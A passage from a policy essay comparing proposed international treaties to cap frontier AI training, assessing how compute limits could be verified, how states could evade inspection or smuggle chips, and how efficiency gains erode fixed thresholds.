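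MIRI hopes for at least as much participation as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has, and the essay cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's programme as ways to deal with states that break the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea from building a bomb. They also write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. By that standard, a coalition that matched the NPT's record would fail. Such a coalition would be much more useful to a government that only wanted to slow the spread of dangerous systems and could tolerate a few exceptions.

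### Where the linkage is

| Proposal | Leading powers accept | Other members do | Other members receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | No building, possession or use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Obey the same ban and report large chip sites | A promise to work on sharing benefits | All members, at a yearly conference |
| Belfield | Safety regulation, with no fixed cap | Adopt approved safety rules; chip makers refuse sales to states without them | Advanced chips; for allies, a possible share in a joint project | Chip-making states, using the findings of an international agency |
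| Scher and colleagues | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP; existing models may run | Obey the same cap, admit inspectors, and deny chips to outsiders | Supervised use of chips, with help on costs | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| AI Futures Project | A pause in 2029, then a ceiling on ability until 2040; public research | Join a consortium that manages AI development | Open research, computing power and robot production | The United States and China first, then the consortium |

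None of the four proposals fully links the leaders' limits to the other states' help.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each stop because the other does, but Malaysia's duties don't depend on what either country does. If the United States trained above the cap, Malaysia would still have to refuse chips to anyone outside the treaty. If Malaysia left in protest, it would have twelve months to hand over or disable every large group of AI chips on its territory. The plan relies mainly on American and Chinese influence, so it resembles the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, with access to chips added.

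Adding a real link would be difficult. A clause that freed every member from its duty to restrict chip exports whenever a leader cheated would spread chips at the most dangerous moment. A better clause would let the chip-making states stop supplying a leader that cheated. This would give Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands some means of holding the United States to its limit. Cutting off supply would work slowly, because the United States would keep the chips it already had, and countries that rely on American protection might not dare to do it.

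Belfield proposes offering access instead of reductions. His agreement would depend on the joint strength of the United States and the allies that control chip production, rather than on cooperation between the two leading powers. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

Plan A comes closest to the bargain. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms-control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead. Other states would benefit from that restraint and from the leaders giving up their secrets and much of their lead. The pause begins in 2029 and most states join by 2030, an order that a country like Malaysia would prefer. But Plan A offers access as well as restraint, so even its success might not confirm the linkage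 hypothesis.

The treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil is a simple ban that applies the same cap to every state. It still links each state's compliance to the others', though crudely. Any state may leave on six months' notice without surrendering its chips, so if a leading state broke the cap, the others could withdraw.

### The complaint about a permanent divide

The NPT recognises only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, and many of its other members have resented this distinction ever since. An AI agreement could cause the same resentment if it made today's ranking of AI powers permanent.

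The cap proposed by Scher and colleagues is formally equal, since it gives no country a right to train above it, but it applies only to new training. A model finished before the agreement took effect could run indefinitely, even if training an identical one afterwards would be illegal. xAI could keep Grok 4, for example, while a Malaysian company could not train a model using more than one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The owners of existing models would not have to share them, although anyone could still run those already published. The rules on chip-making equipment would similarly favour countries that already had chip factories.

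The divide could also last a very long time, because the agreement has no end date and the two leaders would decide when to lift the limits. The proposal's suggested conditions for lifting them include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, and a development project under worldwide monitoring. These conditions would make the decision less arbitrary, but other states would still have no vote on it.

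Scher and colleagues would answer that an unrestricted race is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold power over it. If they are right, Malaysia would be far better off with an unequal cap than with such a race. That is a good reason to prefer their agreement to none, but it doesn't explain why other members should have no seat on the council or no right to use the older models. The agreement could include both without raising the cap.

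Miotti and Wasil's treaty avoids most of the complaint because it would take the strongest systems away from the leading countries too. That probably also makes it the hardest of the four proposals for Washington or Beijing to accept.

Belfield himself names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as chip buyers that might resent his agreement. He replies that American export controls already cut off some countries, and that his plan would give them a way back. This mostly answers the objection that exclusion would be permanent, since a state could qualify by improving its rules. It is a weaker answer to the objection about hierarchy, because a well-regulated buyer would still depend on others for chips and might have no part in the joint frontier project. He also assumes that the controls stay strict. Compared with the paid access that WireScreen describes, his agreement would add a barrier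 for buyers with money but no approved safety rules.

Plan A does the most to close the gap, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also rejects a complete and permanent pause. The plan's drawback is that dozens of companies would work near the ceiling, and any of them might try to exceed it. Its backstop is a threat to destroy the machines that a breakout would need, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

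Incomes might still differ between countries after the technology had spread. In the scenario, by 2035 the American government pays each citizen a dividend on the order of $1 million a year from its AI and robot income. Other governments could tax their own data centres and robot factories, but how much they could pay their citizens would depend on how much of that production the consortium had moved to their countries.

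## Whether limits on the leading powers can be checked, and for how long

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States would each need to know that no company in the other country was secretly training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would first count the chips, then find out where they are and what they are computing.

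According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a country has to prove both that the computing work it declares obeys the rules and that it is doing no large-scale work it hasn't declared. Undeclared work could run in a known data centre alongside permitted jobs, or in a building inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That covers a training run the size of Grok 4's, but much smaller projects could break the draft treaty's cap.

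### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips or their essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and three suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

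Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, production there would have to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because a plant able to make leading AI chips is too large and complex to hide. But they assess only the technology, not whether China would admit American inspectors to its chip plants or whether Taiwan would admit Chinese ones.

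Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A treaty would begin by making every country declare its chips, and small omissions would matter. If 1% of the world's chips went undeclared and each was as fast as an H100, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month.

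### Locating the data centres

Inspectors could carry out the next step with existing methods. They would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

A less intrusive method would check each chip's location remotely. Servers around the world would send the chip signals and time its replies, which the chip would sign with a secret key. The reply times would show the farthest the chip could be from each server. A state that extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another, so this method probably needs better-protected chips than those now in use.

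Outsiders can find some sites without the owner's help. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the buildings that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips. It looked only for large facilities and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better.

### Confirming what known chips are doing

Even after inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre, the owner could still run a secret job on them. Under a method called compute accounting, the owner keeps a register of every job. Inspectors estimate the chips' total computation using sensors such as power meters, then rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust to check the register. Any computation that the declared jobs do not explain could have gone into a forbidden run.

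How accurately inspectors must account for computing use depends on the limit. Under the draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in thirty days. If inspectors could account for 95% of those operations, the remaining 5%, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, would still exceed the draft's cap. At that rate, the unaccounted operations would take more than six years to reach Belfield's proposed threshold of 10²⁶.

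Sensors are one of six sources of evidence, or layers, that Baker and colleagues describe.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its own work | A rival has to trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
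| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use show how much work the chips did, and inspectors rerun samples | The reruns need trusted computers, and technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A small and loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie successfully |
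| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer, if fully built, could supply evidence of compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Some layers are less useful than others to a country like Malaysia. If the CIA told the Malaysian government that China was keeping to its limits, Malaysia would have to trust the agency.

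Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method for chips used only to serve customers. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. Answering questions in text needs little outside traffic, so the owner could keep serving customers without showing inspectors any code. Training one model across many groups needs far more, so the slow connection would make a large training run inefficient. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

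### What is ready and what is not

The three layers that depend on people could come first, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. Work published since their 2025 report is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a network tap, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches its declared job. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to tell jobs apart by power use alone when a state was trying to disguise them, though temporary access to the code would help.

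Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, partly because owners would have to replace their existing chips. These features would also be hard to trust. An inspector cannot examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could never be sure what Nvidia had put inside. The United States and China could, however, make the simpler outside devices together in an older factory.

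Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research. Their most promising exception is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, takes snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can communicate with. A protective case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

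The experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* disagreed much more widely about methods that rely on hardware. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Even at a hundred times that price, production would cost less than one leading cluster in 2028, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The experts disagree about whether the devices would survive an attack by a capable state, and nobody can settle that until engineers have built them and others have tried to break them.

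If an agreement came before the verification technology was ready, governments would have to accept more intrusive checks. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two: a country could let its rival see everything its chips were running, or it could disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they had no power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for disconnecting any chip whose use inspectors cannot verify. Disconnection is very reliable, but the owner loses the income from running existing models. An early agreement could therefore be checked, but winning support for it would be much harder.

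### Searching for hidden chips

All these methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the methods cannot rule out research or training in a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of verification as the limit on training gets lower.

Satellites would help enforce a high limit on computing but would be of little help with a low one. They reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site that size could run roughly 10,000 H100s, which would need about four months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A smaller hidden site would need longer, giving inspectors more time to hear about it from an employee or a supplier. But a site with a thousand H100s would draw only about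 one megawatt and could pass the draft treaty's cap in twelve days.

Dividing the work among several sites makes the search harder. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a developer can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors have to look for small sites even when the limit is high. They would need other sources of information. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing heating and ventilation technicians as well as AI researchers, and running sting operations against people who try to buy unregistered hardware. But small sites employ fewer people, so inspectors would have fewer witnesses to interview.

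Hidden chips should become less of a problem over time if counting chips at the factory works. New chips could not reach hidden sites, so inspectors would only have to find the chips already hidden when the treaty began, and those would wear out. If buyers could still smuggle chips, inspectors would have to keep searching.

### When inspection reveals too much

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to control: how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close look at a widely used technology exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

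Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so countries could agree to limit them without very intrusive inspections. Civilian and military nuclear work look much alike, but nuclear technology has a fairly narrow role, and states have accepted close inspection of it. They found almost no agreements on technologies that were widespread and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. They call this combination the "dead zone".

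Military uses of AI chips seem hard to identify, because the same H100 can help a bank detect fraud or an army choose targets, and an inspector would see no difference. But inspectors could check a limit on training by measuring how many operations each run used, since the limit would apply to a bank's model and an army's alike. Violations would therefore be easier to detect than under a ban on military AI, which Harack and colleagues consider very hard to verify even after years of preparation.

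Checking limits could still expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it makes a country easier to attack. If Chinese inspectors entered an American data centre that also served an intelligence agency, they might learn where the agency did its computing and how much it did. The UN board warns that even these basic facts can be sensitive.

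Harack and colleagues propose to reduce the trade-off with a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. When an American company trained a model, its equipment would calculate a short code from the data and the program. The code would reveal nothing about them but would no longer match if the company later changed either one. The company would then send the encrypted material to the neutral site, where a program that both governments had reviewed would check the code, test whether the training run had obeyed the rules and report only the result. Some AI chips already have the security features this needs, though the UN board doubts that they could withstand attacks from every state.

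The scheme would protect the contents of a training run better than the location of the chips. To address this, Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, and studying whether inspectors could check computers in a shipping container before an army moved them to a secret location. Neither measure would help much where an intelligence agency already shares a building with a commercial customer.

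### The claim that nobody can count and cap AI

The sharpest rejection of the whole approach comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and governments can cap. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count has changed in between. They argue that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. (According to their end note, the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument, which they then edited.)

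An inventory of chips cannot show whether people are following rules on how they use a model, since it would not reveal a fraudulent email. But Harack and colleagues consider computing hardware the best place to apply controls because it is a physical asset, unlike data or algorithms. The UN board adds that inspectors can measure it. Whether a country has spent more than 10²⁴ operations on a training run does not depend on what it later does with the model.

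Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also needs such counting. They want the United States and its allies to deny advanced chips and cloud computing to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they complain that the existing controls leak. Stopping the leaks would require knowing where chips are and who is using them, which is much of what the treaty's inspectors would have to find out. The inspectors' job would be harder in one respect, because they would also have to establish what the chips in a rival's own data centres were doing.

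A stronger argument concerns what happens after inspectors find a violation. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles but did not stop it. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on an AI treaty while American law forces American companies to comply. Good verification addresses this problem only if the United States learns of the cheating in time to respond and is willing to act.

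### Gan's model of the time left to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long that time might be. The model has a leader and a follower that both agree to pause. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and restart. The follower's progress obeys the equation

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

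F is the leader's level of AI capability and F_B is the follower's. On Gan's scale, 0 is an AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems, and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term on the right is the follower's own research, which speeds up as computing power grows (e^(γt)) and as better models help with the research (φ). The second term is diffusion, or knowledge spreading from the leader. It closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower moves ahead.

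In Gan's main example, the leader pauses at 0, with the follower six months behind at about −0.058. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month, which adds 0.0062 in the first month, while the follower's own research adds 0.0014. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and depends more on its own slower research. The follower therefore takes 12 months to make up the six-month gap.

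Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that this doubles research speed every year. After 24 months of compliance, the gap between leader and follower is still 0.058. But if the follower cheats then, its own research starts at 0.0056 a month, four times the earlier rate, and it catches up in 5.74 months. That leaves the leader less than half its original time to respond.

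A short game then shows when the two countries would still prefer to cooperate. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if its rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts, it gets 1. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least about 32%.

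Better monitoring raises p but costs money. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to discover cheating after 18 months on average. The chance of discovery reaches the 32% needed to deter cheating after 6.89 months, so the agreement can hold only while the follower needs at least that long to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 7.10 after a year and a half. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

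Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a great deal.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
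| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

The 31.8-month figure understates what cheaper monitoring might achieve, because Gan's proposed pause lasts only 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the game no longer applies.

### How far to trust the clock

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values behind them. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The risks in the game are also much milder than those in the AI scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model. Under the scenario's risks, a full-speed race is so dangerous that at first the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months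 of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk of catastrophe in full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation is worth less and ends almost immediately.

Gan also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. In the main example, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first after restarting on schedule, so this assumption holds only if a brief lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it in a crisis. The leader can cheat too, and in the main example the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

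The game also omits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since its monitoring uses resources but exposes no secrets. A government that valued its secrets highly would gain less from the agreement, so it could justify less monitoring. It might refuse the agreement from the start, as both countries do in the game when monitoring takes twice the resources.

On the other hand, Gan assumes that the cheating follower uses its whole research programme. This would be difficult if inspectors were watching most of its chips, and a smaller secret programme would take longer to catch up. However, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the initial catch-up time only from 12 to 13.5 months, because most of its early progress comes from diffusion. Gan also takes growth in computing power as given, but a treaty could stop that growth by limiting chip production.

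The dates are therefore much less reliable than the reason for expecting limits to become harder to check. If computing power keeps growing, an agreement that inspectors can barely enforce in its first year will need better monitoring by its third. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose final pause Gan puts at five years, and a bigger one for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which might have to last for decades.

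A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable in the game, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% at the start of the pause would take about four and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. A government that feared only a lost advantage might therefore accept Gan's agreement when one that feared extinction from a single secret superintelligence would not.

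### Reassuring countries that cannot restart

Gan's agreement depends on each country's ability to resume its own programme if the other cheats. Malaysia has no such programme, so if it learned that the United States was breaking the limits, it would have no comparable way to respond. It would therefore want some reason to expect the limits to last before it turned away customers.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it built AI powerful enough to do so. Their version of restraint allows the United States to build such systems, so it is not a reduction, but both require other countries to believe a promise about the future.

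A government can try to make a promise believable by paying for it, but the kind of payment matters. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to the United States whatever its intentions, and that an aggressive US government would later gain another 50 by using its AI against others. A peaceful government would pay up to 10 to reassure its rivals and an aggressive one up to 60, so paying 10 wouldn't show which kind it is. Patell and Guest conclude that neither money already spent nor a fixed series of future payments works well, because the government loses the money however it behaves.

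A penalty that depends on later behaviour works better. The United States could place assets worth more than 50 in escrow, which it would forfeit if it attacked and recover if it kept its promise. An aggressive government would then lose by attacking. A public promise works similarly if breaking it would damage the country's reputation, though American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Patell and Guest warn that the gains from overwhelming power could exceed any deposit. A sincere government may also change its mind, or lose office to one with other aims.

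The strongest assurance would make the forbidden act impossible, for example by building only AI systems that could not help with an attack. But other countries would have to verify that the known systems had this limitation and that there were no secret ones. These are close to the two claims Baker and colleagues set out, and checking the second again requires a search for hidden chips. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether AI could ever give one country such power. Several partial assurances might then be enough to keep those rivals from attacking.

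A leading power could most convincingly assure others that it would keep to a limit on training by reducing its own ability to cheat. The United States could stop building data centres suited to training runs far above the limit, or disconnect some that it already had. Either step would be costly, and would leave a later president with less computing power for suddenly breaking the limit. Malaysia could check part of this itself, even though the draft treaty gives it no right to the inspectors' findings. Commercial satellites can show whether construction has stopped at a very large site, but not whether the chips meant for that site have gone to a hundred small ones.

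## Whether advanced chips can be kept from states outside the agreement

States outside the agreement would have to obtain advanced chips before they could hide them across many small sites, and that should be difficult. Very few companies can make the chips, and customs officers can stop them at borders, though they can't stop a file of model weights. A cluster big enough to train a leading model also draws enough power for satellites to find it.

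The United States has tried to keep its best chips out of China since October 2022, and the results are the main evidence on whether such controls work. That evidence is an imperfect guide to the agreement because China would be a member. The states outside it would mostly be smaller and poorer than China, but they would need far fewer chips to break a low limit.

### Who could close the supply

Besides the United States, four states matter most for producing advanced chips. The Netherlands is indispensable because of ASML's chip-printing machines, and Taiwan because of TSMC's factories. Japan is home to Tokyo Electron, which sells other chip-making tools, and South Korea is home to two of the three companies that make the fast memory used with these chips.

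Chipmaking machines that leaked to states outside the agreement would do damage slowly, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, as *The Closing Window* notes. A finished chip, by contrast, is useful as soon as someone installs it, and it may pass through several countries first. In November 2026 the United States named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher than normal risk of diversion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An agreement would need cooperation from customs services and data-centre operators in those countries, as well as from the four producers.

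### What reached China anyway

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up Chinese companies' computing power by source.

| Source | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
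| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About two thirds of the total therefore came from foreign suppliers, despite more than three years of controls. But the total was only about a seventh of the world's compute, and some of the foreign chips were weaker models that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls.

The smuggling figure is among the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly disappeared or went to China, almost nine tenths of them in two cases. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raises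 the total to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, and gives about 700,000.

The two organisations' estimates are close, but they are not independent, because both build on work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips in 2024. A single American indictment was enough to raise ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips.

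American investigators have usually learned of these shipments long afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a case in which prosecutors filed charges in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. Discovery after three years may still lead to a conviction, but it comes too late to stop a training run that takes days. Trade records also suggest smuggling beyond this case. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

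A state outside the agreement could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days with a hundredth of the chips China obtained, or some 6,600 H100-equivalents. Repeating Grok 4's training run with those chips would take almost two and a half years.

China's membership would remove one large cause of the leaks. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that American rules restrict, so smugglers have had a big, open market. Under the bargain, Chinese and American customs officers would be looking for the same shipments. Smugglers could still sell to other countries, but few of those could buy on China's scale.

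### Chips that stay put and work for someone else

Companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power abroad. From October 2023, American rules barred companies from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese demand moved to data centres in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

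The Commerce Department tried to close this route on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Russia or one of twenty other listed countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ByteDance's use of 36,000 chips in Malaysia now depends on American permission, unless it qualifies for a narrow exemption.

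The rule's limit equals the full computing power of about 750 H100s. A customer renting just under that limit could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about sixteen days, but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶. The rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier cluster, but an agreement with a low cap would need a much stricter rule, or inspectors who could see what the rented chips were doing.

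The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise companies that computing services fell outside its export rules. The department had also supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests it doubted that it already had the authority. Congress may settle the matter, since a bill now before it also covers remote access.

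### The chips that China turned down

A government that imposes export controls can also relax them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved version of the H100. A rule issued the next month capped these shipments at half of what Nvidia supplied to US customers and required independent testing. The chips had to pass through American territory, where the government collected a 25% cut.

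Engadget reported in May 2026 that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (*US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). The H200 is an older chip, but still a good one. In December 2025, H100s, H200s and related chips provided most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, according to IFP, an American think tank.

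The Chinese government then held up most of the H200s. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and reportedly feared that the Americans might have tampered with the H200s as they passed through the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, then stopped shipments in November without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

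Those 600,000 chips have nearly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One government's change of policy can therefore matter as much as years of smuggling, and a bargain meant to last for decades would have to survive many changes of government. Most of the draft agreements offer access to chips as a reward. China could refuse that access in this case because it has a chip industry to protect. The reward should be worth more to Malaysia, which has no such alternative.

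China's own AI chip industry is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, chiefly because it cannot get enough fast memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's main chip manufacturer could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But that figure counts only the processors, which need memory to be useful for AI.

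IFP attributes China's production problems to American and allied controls on chip-making equipment. If so, those controls have worked better than the controls on finished chips. But even a small Chinese output would more than supply the states outside the agreement, so the bargain would need China to restrict its own exports too.

### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to carry a means of tracking their location or the owner's inventory. In early December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill had cleared the last obstacle to joining the annual defence package. Congress still had to vote on the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

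Nvidia and other companies had earlier said that tracking the location of chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Nvidia software that can report the location of their chips to American auditors. This makes it hard to keep objecting to tracking on technical grounds, at least for customers who cooperate.

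*The Closing Window* proposes that new chips should work only if they can prove where they are. The check would have to be difficult to switch off, because a smuggler would not cooperate. It would not help with the millions of chips already sold, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments should start tracking by other means, including resale records. A location check would also miss a chip that was in the Malaysian data centre where it belonged but was working for a forbidden customer.

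People may notice export violations that don't show up in data from the chips. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines collected from companies that broke the export rules, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed the House's approval.

### How better methods wear down a threshold

A training threshold can weaken even if no chip leaks, because training methods keep improving. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of g each year, a model that needs C₀ operations today will need, after t years,

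C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need 1/81 as much after four years of threefold yearly gains (3⁴ = 81), or 1/1,296 as much if the yearly gains were sixfold (6⁴ = 1,296). The last column shows how long sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would take to train it.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after four years | Time on sixteen H100s |
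|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | About two years |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²² | Nine days |
| Sixfold | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | Thirteen hours |

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of the actual rate ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After four years at sixtyfold, the same sixteen chips would finish the job in about five seconds. That is hard to believe, so the highest estimates probably reflect a burst of progress that cannot last, or gains that would not carry over to such small runs. But even a threefold yearly rate would be a serious problem for a fixed cap.

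The drafters fear the day when a dangerous model fits under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, not the models that fit under it today. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, but suppose it is 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times the cap. If better methods cut the required computation by a factor of g each year, the model will fit after ln(1000)/ln(g) years. That is 6.3 years at a threefold yearly gain, 3.9 years at sixfold and 1.7 years at sixtyfold.

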